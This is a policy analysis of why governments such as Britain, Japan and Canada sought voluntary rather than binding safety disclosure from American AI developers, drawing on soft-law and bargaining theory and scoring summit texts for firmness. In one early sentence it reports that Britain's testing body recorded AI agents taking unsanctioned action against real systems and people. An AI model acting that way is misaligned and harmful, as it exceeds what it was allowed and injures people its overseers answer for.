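# Why middle powers settled for voluntary disclosure rather than binding demands on foreign AI labs

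## What governments asked of foreign AI developers, and the explanations offered

Since 2023 the governments of Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia and South Korea, among others, have asked American AI companies for information about the dangers of their most powerful models. Compliance has mostly been voluntary. Governments usually seek a pledge signed at a summit or an agreement between a developer and a government testing body, and a company that refuses faces no fine. Politicians, officials and policy researchers have given several explanations for this restraint, including a shortage of testers, which calls for more funding, and fear of losing access to the models, which calls for more bargaining power.

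### The states and the companies

Frontier developers are companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Nearly all of them are American or Chinese. According to *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a report by the Brussels think tank CERRE, a handful of American firms (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and X) appear to be at the frontier, with smaller rivals such as Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China. Amazon and Microsoft are among the report's backers.

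A middle power here is a state with real economic and diplomatic weight that does not lead in frontier AI. Scholars of international relations have no agreed definition of the term, and AI researchers draw the line in slightly different places. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) includes any jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but still matters as a market, a regional rule-maker or a negotiator. France and Canada are borderline cases because France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere train general-purpose models, but with too little training compute to count as frontier developers. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP, and California law sets the frontier at 10^26. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a study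 of national AI strategies by the London policy institute Chatham House, defines a middle power as one that cannot compete with the United States and China but still aims to influence how AI develops.

Middle powers have good reason to want safety information about foreign models. Training determines what a model can do, and every product that uses the model inherits its abilities. In an example from Schwab and colleagues, a model's training data and safety tuning determine whether it can produce sexual images of children, and those images can then appear in any country the model reaches. Accidents have made the worry more concrete. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, recorded nineteen cases across ten test runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people.

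Governments also prefer to learn about models before release. Blaise Metreweli, the chief of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, told the Doha Forum in December 2026 that "released models cannot be recalled" (Constantin, 2026, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*). The warning applies most literally to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Metreweli asked, but did not require, developers in America and China to open their models to independent testers before release (Lin, 2026, *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*).

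Pre-release access lets a government test a model before the public can use it. Market access lets a country's people and firms use the model once it is on sale. A country can lose pre-release access and still have market access.

### Four things a government can ask for

Disclosure is voluntary when a developer chooses to give safety information or model access and no law punishes refusal. A binding demand is a legal duty to disclose, test or give access, backed by a penalty. Texts of both kinds vary in firmness, meaning how strongly they bind a developer. Readers can judge this from the verbs used, who is named, the deadline, how compliance is checked and the penalty.

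Most of the examples below come from *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which CSIS, a Washington think tank, compares American state laws, European rules and company pledges.

| Request | Voluntary version | Binding version |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety policies | Twenty companies pledged at Seoul in May 2024 to publish their safety frameworks | California's S.B. 53 requires large developers to publish theirs |
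| Incident reports | A developer publishes an account of an accident if it chooses, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in July 2026 | New York's RAISE Act gives a developer 72 hours to report, or 24 if someone's life is in imminent danger |
| Test results | A developer decides whether to hire outside testers and what to publish | Illinois's S.B. 315 requires evaluation by a third party |
| Pre-release access | Five developers signed agreements with the American government's testing centre, CAISI | A clause that British ministers proposed in October 2026 would let officials inspect developers and test their systems |

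A government needs only a competent reader to review a published policy, but it needs engineers and secure computers to make use of pre-release access. Outside testing has also met the most resistance. Legislators in California and New York, who have undisputed authority over the developers, included third-party evaluation in drafts of their laws and then removed it.

Middle powers have mostly kept their requests to foreign AI developers voluntary. Schwab and colleagues reviewed the legal texts of twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, as they stood on 30 July 2026, and found only 22 percent of the relevant provisions in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee Britain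 early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company and the government disagree about safety.

### Five explanations and two rivals

Ministers have been most open about dependence on American firms and computing power. Jonathan Reynolds, the British business secretary, told the BBC on 6 December 2026 that a legal step would be a problem if Britain "lost access to the frontier models" as a result, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. While Reynolds's concern was market access, officials have a narrower worry about pre-release access. According to a Guardian report that Constantin cites, they fear that AISI could lose its early access to American tools if Britain created a new regulator. A Chatham House chapter on the obstacles to international cooperation says that anxiety over access has made middle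 powers in general less keen on strict rules. The dependence extends beyond models, since American companies also dominate AI chips and cloud computing. In June 2026 the US government temporarily blocked foreigners from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, although CSIS describes the order as part of an American response to the models' growing abilities and mentions no foreign law as its cause.

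Hopes for investment would produce the same caution even if no one made a threat, because a minister hoping for a large investment may shelve a bill merely because the company is still deciding where to build. The British government came to office promising to regulate AI and, in the words of Chatham House's chapter, "has instead focused on securing US investment". According to the institute's study of national strategies, Britain's AI action plan has prompted more than £14 billion of inward investment commitments.

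The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened with a call to remove "red tape and onerous regulation", which gave governments that wanted to stay close to Washington another reason to avoid binding rules. Chatham House describes alignment as the most coherent strategy for many middle powers. Under this strategy, a state commits to one superpower's technology in return for guaranteed access and preferential treatment. This is advice and doesn't show that any government acted on it. The institute's chapter on cooperation comes closer to a factual claim when it describes British ministers as seeking a business environment more like America's. Brookings, a Washington institute, is more worried about the risks of alignment and urges middle powers to keep dependence from turning into subordination.

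A government may also ask for little because it lacks the means to use more. Chatham House's chapter makes this argument about regulators in general, who lack the computers, expertise and legal authority to evaluate a company's model independently. In Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), Metreweli compared AISI's £80 million a year with more than £2 trillion of AI spending worldwide, a ratio of at least 25,000 to one. The ratio overstates the handicap, because testing a model costs far less than building one. Metreweli also drew the opposite conclusion from the disparity and asked developers to give more.

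Few people openly argue that middle powers avoided binding demands for fear of seeming protectionist. Chatham House again comes closest, listing "fears over a US backlash" among the reasons for the EU's retreat from strict rules, but that concerns Europe and retaliation more than appearances. The reasoning is still easy to infer. If a country has no frontier developers of its own, a law that covers only frontier developers will apply only to foreign companies. California's law applies to models above 10^26 FLOP from companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and CSIS estimated in mid-2026 that two developers, OpenAI and xAI, met both thresholds. If Britain copied those thresholds, its law would cover only American companies, and an American trade negotiator could call it a barrier to trade.

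A simpler possible alternative to all five explanations is that governments sincerely think soft rules suit a technology that changes every few months. CERRE finds that a group of governments including those of Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore prefers guidelines and existing law, hoping both to encourage innovation and to keep AI safe. But wanting flexibility does not by itself rule out legislation. According to CSIS, European legislators wrote broad duties into the EU's AI Act and left the details to a voluntary code because generative AI was so new.

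The other rival explanation is doubt about extraterritorial reach, which is a law's application to companies outside the country that passed it. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports Reynolds as saying that no single country could pass a law to regulate frontier AI and that it was "not as easy" as legislating the risks away. CERRE attributes the same doubt to middle powers generally, who it says do not think they can exert more control over firms beyond their jurisdiction and expect rules on their own smaller firms to widen the gap. Anton Leicht, a sceptic whose argument Schwab and colleagues summarise, holds that extraterritorial laws worked for earlier technologies while they attracted little political attention, and that those conditions no longer hold. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, replies that Parliament can still set the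 terms for AI sold in Britain. He is right that a state can regulate at the point of sale, but it cannot make a developer stay in the market, so the doubt about reach becomes a fear of losing access.

### What each explanation predicts

If these accounts differ in substance, they should leave different traces.

| Explanation | Timing | Firmest countries | In private, officials should | In public, officials should |
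|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Requests soften as reliance grows or after a scare over access | Those with their own developers or a hold on the supply chain | Worry about losing models or early testing | Praise partnership with developers |
| Investment | Bills stall around large deals | Those with little American money in prospect | Weigh rules against named projects | Talk of growth and jobs |
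| US alignment | Requests soften from 2025 and harden if Washington does | Those least tied to Washington | Sound out American officials before drafting | Stress a shared approach |
| Weak capacity | Demands grow as testing bodies grow | Those with the best testers, Britain above all | Admit they could not use more access | Announce budgets and recruitment |
| Fear of seeming protectionist | Bills stall during trade talks | Those whose own firms the law would also cover | Pass on objections from trade departments | Insist that rules treat all nationalities alike |
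| Belief in soft rules | No break in 2025; law comes as the technology settles | No link to dependence; domestic firms get soft rules too | Give the same reasons as in public | Argue for flexibility |
| Doubt about reach | Little change without a treaty | Large markets, such as the EU | Cite legal advice on enforcement | Call for international agreement |

The column on countries is the easiest to check against published law. Dependence, for instance, varies because middle powers occupy different places in the AI supply chain and have different sources of leverage, as the Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge points out. The best known is the Dutch firm ASML's machines for making advanced chips. If dependence is what restrains governments, those with such leverage should ask for more. Britain is a useful case because the rows lead to opposite expectations. Its testing body has an international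 reputation, so if capacity is the explanation, Britain should be among the firmest, yet its reliance on American models and money should make it one of the softest.

Timing is less reliable evidence of alignment with the United States. On 9 October 2026 President Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Three days later the British government announced in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that it would look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. That order fits the alignment explanation, but both governments had watched the same run of accidents that year, and each could have acted on those alone.

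### Why motives are hard to prove

Officials' private remarks would best distinguish between the explanations, but they are the evidence outsiders see least. The public learned of the fear for AISI's early access, for example, through a newspaper's account of unnamed officials. Public statements are plentiful, but officials word them with their audiences in mind. When Byrne asked about the government's approach to regulation in September 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, answered that it was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026), which fits every row of the table. A threat can also leave no record, because a minister who expects a company to withdraw may drop a proposal before anyone at the company has heard of it.

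Several explanations can be true at once because they affect different parts of the same decision. Weak capacity reduces what a government would gain from a binding demand, doubt about its reach makes the demand seem less likely to succeed, and dependence means it loses more if the developer leaves. A government facing all three might hold back even if one disappeared, so showing that one was present does not show that it was decisive. Reynolds gave two of these reasons in a single interview, and added that much of the race was a contest between the United States and China.

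The premise that middle powers settled for voluntary disclosure is open to question. South Korea and the EU have passed binding rules, and the British clause of October 2026 would apply to AI companies anywhere in the world, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan said that month, but eight weeks later Reynolds rejected a legal duty to test models before release. Countries other than middle powers also rely on voluntary measures. The American executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary framework for government access to models before release, even though the United States does not depend on foreign developers and has jurisdiction over its own. Kenya and Nigeria, which have far less influence over the AI industry than Britain or Japan, are drafting some of the most demanding duties on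 AI providers in Schwab and colleagues' sample.

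## What theories of bargaining and soft law predict

As Guzman and Meyer point out in *International Soft Law* (2010), states often negotiate an agreement at length and then declare it non-binding, which large companies rarely do with important contracts. Scholars have explained this in several ways, and a separate body of work explains when one government can make foreign companies follow its rules. Neither body of work was written about AI, so both apply to it only in part.

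### Why states choose soft law

The standard account is a 2000 article by Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, which Shaffer and Pollack summarise in *Hard vs. Soft Law* (2010). Abbott and Snidal rate an agreement by obligation (whether it binds in law), precision (how exactly it describes the required conduct) and delegation (whether a third party interprets and enforces it). Hard law scores high on all three, and law becomes softer as any of them weakens. A company's summit pledge can therefore be soft even if it is precise, as can a binding statute that demands "suitable" testing without defining it.

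In this account, states tend to choose hard law when cooperation is valuable and a partner could do a lot of damage by cheating. They choose soft law when agreement is hard to reach because there are many parties, the facts are uncertain, the politics are sensitive or the gains are uneven. Soft law is also easier to revise and takes away less of a state's sovereignty.

For a middle power dealing with AI developers, the facts are uncertain and the politics are sensitive, which favours soft law. But there are only a handful of developers, and each is obviously tempted to stop cooperating when a safety test would delay a launch, which favours hard law. The point about sovereignty hardly applies, because a disclosure law, unlike a treaty, restricts a company rather than the state that adopts it.

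Guzman and Meyer also argue that states may prefer weaker promises because retaliation between states hurts both sides, and breaking a weaker promise does less harm. When one company breaks a contract with another, by contrast, the damages it pays go to the other company. A fine on an AI developer looks more like contract damages, since the government collects the money. But if the developer can respond by leaving the market, enforcement hurts both sides and the argument applies again.

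They also argue that states keep rules soft when they doubt the rules will still be suitable later, because a soft rule is easier to abandon. This is close to the belief that soft rules suit a fast-changing technology. Under voluntary disclosure, however, the developer can abandon the rule more easily than anyone else, and its reasons may have nothing to do with better policy.

Shaffer and Pollack come closest to the idea that governments "settled" for less. They suggest that states trying to counter existing international law choose harder instruments when they are sure of their interests and have enough power or supporters, and otherwise settle for softer ones. By analogy, a middle power acting alone would ask for voluntary disclosure even if it wanted binding demands.

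Soft-law theory is hard to test by looking at whether or when binding law follows. Abbott and Snidal regard soft law as sometimes a step toward binding law and sometimes the better choice in itself. Their view would fit both a 2024 pledge followed by a 2026 bill and a pledge that never led to a bill.

### When a market can set rules for foreign companies

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to set global standards through its market, without treaties or threats. In *Exporting Standards* (2014), she sets out five conditions for it.

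| Condition | Why it matters | Does a middle power meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Large consumer market | Companies can't afford to leave | Japan perhaps; the others are doubtful |
| Regulatory capacity | Officials must be able to write rules and punish breaches | In part; Britain has expert testers, but a voluntary arrangement gives them no penalty to impose |
| Preference for strict rules | The strictest rule is the one that spreads | Varies, and is part of what needs explaining |
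| Targets that can't move | Companies can't escape by relocating | Yes for a country's AI users; no for investment in data centres |
| Conduct that companies can't divide by country | One rule everywhere is cheaper than several | Likely for tests before release; less so for reports to a regulator |

Bradford counted the EU, the United States, China and Japan as having markets large enough to use as leverage. Japan's economy was then worth more than $5 trillion, compared with about $17 trillion for the EU. In a 2021 interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford said that only the EU met all five conditions.

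A market's size matters relative to a company's sales elsewhere. EU rules on scrapping old cars changed little at American carmakers, which sold almost no cars in Europe, but Korean and Japanese carmakers with many European customers adapted. For a middle power, the relevant measure is therefore the share of a developer's revenue that comes from users in that country, and national income is only a rough guide to it.

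A binding demand could still work for a middle power that fails Bradford's test, because it needs less than a Brussels effect. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) distinguishes a company's decision to stay in the regulated market from its later decision whether to follow the same rule elsewhere. The EU sets a global standard only if the company does both. A British minister who wants incident reports only needs the company to stay in the British market.

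If testing for one country means delaying a release everywhere, the developer will consider what the delay would cost it worldwide before agreeing to stay in that country's market. It may also worry that other governments will make the same demand once they see it comply.

Bradford answered the charge that the EU's competition cases were protectionist by arguing that the cases mostly benefited other American companies, some of which had brought the complaints. A British government worried about seeming protectionist could defend a law on frontier developers in a similar way, since there would be no British rival to favour, though the law would still burden only American companies.

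### A worked example

Suppose a developer earns a profit R in a country. A new law would cost it C to obey, and obeying would cost a further P because governments elsewhere would make similar demands. The developer stays if

R > C + P.

Leicht similarly argues in *a roadmap for ai middle powers* that in countries where few profitable businesses use AI, operating costs can make it unprofitable to offer the full range of products. All the figures below are invented.

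| Case | R | C | P | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country acts alone | 3 | 2 | 5 | Leaves |
| Two countries pass the same rule | 6 | 2 | 5 | Leaves |
| Three countries pass the same rule | 9 | 2 | 5 | Stays |
| Three countries pass three different rules | 9 | 6 | 5 | Leaves |
| One country copies a rule that is already common elsewhere | 3 | 2 | 0 | Stays |

In the first case, the developer would profit under the law if it considered that country alone. It leaves only because staying would set a precedent. Three countries acting together can keep it in the market if they agree on a single rule that it can satisfy once. If each writes its own rule at a cost of 2, it takes six. The last row suggests that a cautious government would be safer copying duties that California or the EU already imposes, because the precedent then exists whatever the developer does.

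The government has its own calculation. It gains B if the developer complies and loses L if the developer leaves, and it does not know which will happen. If p is the chance of compliance, a demand is worth making when pB is greater than (1 − p)L, which rearranges to

p > L / (B + L).

With B = 1 and L = 4, the government needs to be more than 80 percent sure of compliance. If the country relies more heavily on the models, so that L = 9, the government needs to be more than 90 percent sure. A developer can therefore deter a law even if it probably would have stayed.

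Voluntary disclosure also raises the required chance. Suppose the developer already discloses, by choice, half of what the law would secure. The law would then add only 0.5, while the government would lose 4.5 if the developer left, because it would lose the voluntary half along with the models. The required chance rises from 0.8 to 0.9. Weak testing capacity has a similar effect. If officials could use only a quarter of the information, B would fall to 0.25 and the required chance would rise to about 0.94.

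In the example, a developer either leaves or stays, but it also has milder options. It could delay a launch, hold back its best model, or end early access for government testers while still selling to the public. Each option would harm the country less than a full exit, which lowers L, but it would also harm the developer less, which makes the threat more credible.

### Adding the developer's home government

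A developer's home government can punish the country that passes the law, for instance with tariffs. Let T be the expected cost of retaliation, meaning its likelihood multiplied by the damage, and suppose that retaliation comes whether or not the developer complies. The government now needs

p > (L + T) / (B + L).

With B = 1, L = 4 and T = 0.5, the required chance of compliance rises from 0.8 to 0.9. At T = 1 it reaches 1, and above that a demand is not worth making even if the developer is certain to comply. Acting together may not help much here, since three countries can keep a developer in their markets and still each face a tariff.

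The home government can also cut off supply. If a developer is 95 percent likely to comply, but there is a one in five chance that its government would respond to the law by blocking exports, the country's chance of keeping both the models and the disclosure is 76 percent, below the 80 percent it needs. The AI Frontiers article *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes a world in which great powers attach conditions to AI exports and trade access for resources or manufacturing capacity. In that world, a rule that displeased the exporting government could put the whole arrangement at risk.

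However, a government should count only the extra risk that its law creates. If a cut-off like that of June 2026 is equally likely whether or not a country legislates, it lowers the expected gain and the expected loss from a demand in the same proportion. The required chance therefore stays at 0.8, and holding back does not protect the country from the cut-off.

### Why no country wants to go first

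The three countries in the example would all gain from acting together, but none can safely go first, because a country that legislates alone loses the developer. If a country expects the other two to decide independently, it must believe that each is at least 89 percent likely to follow before it legislates, because otherwise the chance that both follow is below 80 percent.

When three countries are enough for a demand to succeed, a fourth is also tempted to leave it to them. Australia, for example, can read a safety report published under British law, and it benefits when the developer repairs a fault that British testers found. It gets both benefits without risking anything. Each of the four countries would rather let the other three act, but if two of them wait, the demand fails.

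The fear of going first and the temptation to stay out need different remedies. Governments could address the fear by passing laws that take effect only when their partners have done the same. Even an informal plan might be enough, since Guzman and Meyer argue that soft law works well where every state wants to follow the plan once the others do. Such a plan would do little about the temptation to stay out. To reduce that, the group would have to reserve some benefit for members, such as confidential test results.

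A powerful outsider can also break up the group. Shaffer and Pollack observe that the United States and the EU can play smaller countries off against each other through bilateral talks. In the example, one side deal is enough to do this, because if one of the three drops out, R falls to 6 and the developer leaves the other two.

Policy institutes nevertheless keep recommending joint action. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) concludes from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger together, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* argues that they can collectively preserve a freedom of choice that none could secure alone. The example supports both claims, but it also shows why governments may not follow this good advice, since every government can agree that a joint demand would be best and still prefer to wait.

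### The case that middle powers have unused leverage

The argument so far has assumed that a middle power has nothing to bargain with except its customers. Critics of the cautious view think this badly understates its position. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 call for grant proposals, lists the chip supply chain, data centre construction, independent evaluation, talent and market power among middle powers' assets. The foundation is an advocate, and was offering about $10 million for work on building and using that leverage.

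The strongest asset is Dutch chip equipment. ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and Chatham House treats it as the model of a country becoming indispensable in one part of the supply chain. South Korea's main asset is memory chips. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, January 2026) cites a projection that Korea would make about 19 percent of the world's semiconductors by 2025, including over 60 percent of memory chips.

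Tran calls countries like South Korea, Singapore and India "technological swing states". They have real technical capacity and room to manoeuvre between the United States and China, but cannot impose rules on everyone else. South Korea gains leverage by delaying commitments. After Washington restricted chip exports to China in 2022, Seoul obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying American equipment to their factories in China. A middle power can therefore win concessions from Washington, but this one protected Korean companies' existing business and required nothing of any AI developer. By mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might withdraw the waivers.

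Singapore's advantage is trust. Tran argues that because nobody can fully explain a large model's behaviour by looking inside it, authority passes to the institutions that audit and certify models. By the same reasoning, Britain's testers could give it leverage, though less than control over chip equipment would, because a developer needs lithography machines to get its chips but needs a foreign certificate only if customers or regulators insist on one. India's influence is softer still. Tran credits it with moving the language of the G20's 2023 summit towards development and inclusion.

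A government gains leverage over a company once the company has built data centres in its country. Before construction, the company can compare countries and choose the most welcoming, as Bradford's distinction between mobile capital and immobile consumers implies. Once it has paid for the buildings and power connections, leaving becomes expensive. A government that wants to use this leverage does best to legislate after construction, but the company can then reasonably complain that the rules have changed.

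How much any of this is worth depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Carnegie Endowment, October 2026), by Winter-Levy, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil, sets out four futures: Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. They differ in how fast the best models improve and how far those models stay ahead of cheap alternatives, a gap the paper calls the "frontier premium".

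In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and a few American companies have a large lead, with systems that nobody can copy. Security agencies press to limit who may use these systems. The paper suggests that the best option for some middle powers is to hold a place in the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off. According to the paper, such positions are valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those most dangerous to middle powers.

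The frontier premium corresponds roughly to L in the worked example. If an open model is nearly as good as the one a country would lose, L might fall to 1, and the government would need only a 50 percent chance of compliance. A wide gap raises L and makes governments cautious, unless they have something the US government needs.

Leicht and Ball prefer a different route in *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), arguing that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Adoption strengthens a country's bargaining position by making it a better customer, which raises R, but weakens it by making the country more reliant on the models, which raises L. In the example, a country that doubled its market would reach R = 6, still too little to keep the developer from leaving, and would have more to lose.

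The main weakness in the leverage argument is that a country can use its leverage only so many times, and most proponents of the argument want to use it to secure access to models. The Carnegie paper recommends using chokepoints for this purpose. Forethought, in a newsletter on middle powers, likewise proposes helping the United States against China in return for continued access, and concedes that it is hard to see what Britain could realistically do if Washington refused. A government that threatened to withhold chip equipment to obtain incident reports would risk its protection against a complete cut-off, as well as its own companies' sales.

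The assets are also unevenly spread and slow to build. Britain, Canada and Australia have no equivalent of ASML, so they would need the Netherlands or South Korea to take risks on their behalf, which brings back the collective-action problem. The Carnegie paper's example of a successful bet, Taiwan's investment in semiconductors, dates from the early 1980s.

### What the models leave open about motives

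These models can show when restraint would be sensible, but not why a particular government held back, because different reasons produce the same behaviour. Suppose two governments each think a developer is 85 percent likely to comply. The first relies heavily on the developer's AI systems, with B = 1 and L = 9, so compliance would have to be 90 percent likely before it legislated. The second is less reliant, with L = 4, but has few testers, so B = 0.25 and its threshold is 94 percent. Both stay silent, and an outsider couldn't tell them apart, even though the first would legislate if it became less dependent and the second if it hired more testers.

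The models also do not show that anyone made the calculation. Tran studies how states gain influence "irrespective of deliberate intent" and does not assume that the three countries followed a conscious strategy. Bradford regards the EU's global reach as largely an unintended result of building its own internal market. A government's motives for making no rule may likewise differ from the effects. Its ministers may have sincerely preferred voluntary disclosure, or spent the parliamentary time on something else.

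## How firm the official texts were, 2023 to 2026

Governments and AI companies wrote down many of their agreements, so outsiders can see how much a developer promised, though not always why. None of the main international texts carried a penalty, but some were much firmer than others. The firmest came out of the Seoul summit in May 2024, eight months before the change of administration in Washington.

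### A score for firmness

Each of the five parts of firmness can earn up to two points.

| Part | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | Invitation, plan or statement of value ("encouraged", "should") | Promise ("will", "undertake", "commit") | Legal duty |
| Addressee | Nobody in particular | A type of organisation | Named companies, or a class that a law defines |
| Deadline | None | A stage, such as "before release", or a date that matters little | A fixed date or number of hours |
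| Outside checking | None | An outside body collects reports or runs tests if developers agree | An authority can demand evidence |
| Penalty | None | Public naming or expulsion from a scheme | A fine or ban |

The firmness of a text can vary from one paragraph to the next, so the scores below apply to the clause in each text that comes closest to a demand for publication, testing or reporting.

| Text | Date | Verb | Addressee | Deadline | Checking | Penalty | Total |
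|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Hiroshima code of conduct | October 2023 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Bletchley testing statement | November 2023 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| OECD reporting framework | February 2025 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Dumfries House Principles | December 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

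Some of these points are debatable. A stricter scorer might decide that "before release" is not a deadline and deduct a point from each of the first three texts, which would widen Seoul's lead. Adding up the points also gives a list of names the same weight as a fine, which makes the pledges look firmer than they are. A text could earn six points without including any penalty, and a developer could still ignore it without legal consequences.

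### The texts in date order

Later texts elsewhere followed the pattern of the White House pledges of July 2023. Seven companies signed at first, eight more followed in September and Apple joined the following year, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Their eight commitments included testing models for dangers such as help with building weapons, sharing information with governments and protecting the parameters of unreleased models from theft. The companies intended to follow the pledges until regulation on the same issues came into force.

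In October 2023 the G7, which includes Britain, Canada and Japan, issued the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, available from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It lists eleven actions as "voluntary guidance". Under the code, developers should test their systems before release, publish a report on every significant new one and share information with public authorities "as appropriate". The code uses "should" even for legal obligations, stating that companies "should also comply with applicable legal frameworks". Its only "must" applies to states, which must respect human rights law.

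Days later, at Bletchley Park, ten countries, the EU and the leading developers agreed that it was important to test the next generation of models together. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that developers have a "responsibility" to devise and carry out safety tests, and that governments "recognise their increasing role" in seeing that outsiders also test models before and after release. The statement was a step toward outside checking because governments planned to build their own testing bodies, and Britain had just launched one. However, no named company promised in it to hand over a model.

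The language became more exact at Seoul. On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, nine of them American, had agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces in full. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable. It also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

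That last promise is weaker than it sounds because each company chooses its own thresholds. A company may change its approach later if it publicly explains why, and it may withhold commercially sensitive details if publishing them would do more harm than good. It must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its models.

Ministers at Seoul were no firmer about their own commitments. In their statement, which Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications has published, they called it "imperative to guard against the full spectrum of AI risks" and affirmed a "shared intent to take meaningful steps".

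The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a reporting framework for the Hiroshima code on 7 February 2025. Companies describe how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes their answers. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* gives 15 April 2025 as the closing date for the first round. The deadline had little force because companies could file later and filing was voluntary.

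King Charles brought AI executives together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and ten principles followed on 4 December. They score zero, though they contain some of the strongest verbs of any of these texts. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) reproduces one heading as "AI must serve human beings and the environment". The subject of that sentence is AI, so it doesn't require any company to do anything in particular.

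The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others as contributing people to the work, but it lists no signatories. The foundation, a British charity that runs discussions on international affairs, says the aim "is not to prescribe a regulatory system". The practical notes under each heading are more concrete. According to Thesis9, one calls for a way to appeal to a human whenever AI is involved in the most serious decisions about health or justice.

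### A promise and a law side by side

The Seoul commitment to publish a framework scored five points, but the commitment to share information privately is much weaker. Under the seventh commitment, a company that keeps details out of its public reports "should still share" them with trusted actors, including its home government, "as appropriate". New York's RAISE Act, one of the laws CSIS compared, addresses the related problem of what a developer must tell the authorities after an accident.

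| Part | Seoul, seventh commitment | Points | RAISE Act, incident reports | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | "Should" | 0 | Legal duty | 2 |
| Addressee | Sixteen named companies | 2 | Developers within the Act's definition | 2 |
| Deadline | None | 0 | 72 hours, or 24 if a life is at risk | 2 |
| Outside checking | None | 0 | Officials get a report, but depend on the developer to notice the incident | 1 |
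| Penalty | None | 0 | Legal penalty | 2 |
| Total | | 2 | | 9 |

If a developer learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday of an incident that the Act covers, and nobody's life is at risk, it must report the incident to New York by 9 a.m. on Thursday. Under the Seoul clause, the company could wait a month, or tell the US government but not the British one, and in either case say it had kept its word.

Governments could have closed much of this gap without legislating. If the companies had promised they "will report serious incidents within 72 hours" to a list of testing bodies, the clause would have scored six points and still been voluntary. The companies did accept a similar deadline for publication, so caution about passing laws cannot explain why the sharing clause is so loose. Perhaps the developers resisted, or officials with few testers saw little use for confidential details and did not press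 for a firmer clause.

The law behind a text can matter more than its verb. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares company policies with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code's provisions usually open with "Signatories will", much like the Seoul text. But the code explains how to meet duties under the AI Act, so a company that rejects the code is still subject to the Act.

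### Who receives the information

Even if every developer had fully kept these promises, most middle powers would have had a weak claim to the information. The UK government's Bletchley statement gives governments a role in outside tests of models "developed within their countries". For nearly all frontier models, that means the United States or China. Governments plan to share test results with countries whose people only use the models, "where sharing can be done safely, securely and appropriately".

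The Seoul commitments follow the same division. They refer repeatedly to "home governments", which AGORA's copy defines as the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. Canada is home to one of the original signatories, Cohere, and South Korea to two, Naver and Samsung. Britain, which announced the commitments jointly with South Korea, is home to none. Google DeepMind does much of its work in London, but its parent company is headquartered in California.

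No middle power gave up its right to legislate. A company may still count the British government among its "trusted actors", and the Bletchley statement leaves countries free to protect their own citizens from models made elsewhere. But these governments signed texts that treated oversight of frontier developers as mainly the responsibility of the developers' home governments. This fits the explanation that middle powers doubted their reach over foreign companies, and they were writing this way as early as November 2023.

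The British government made the outcome of Bletchley sound firmer than it was. A press release announced agreement that governments "have a role in seeing that external safety testing" of frontier models takes place, but left out that this applied only to models developed in their own countries, which was the most important part for Britain.

### How the wording changed

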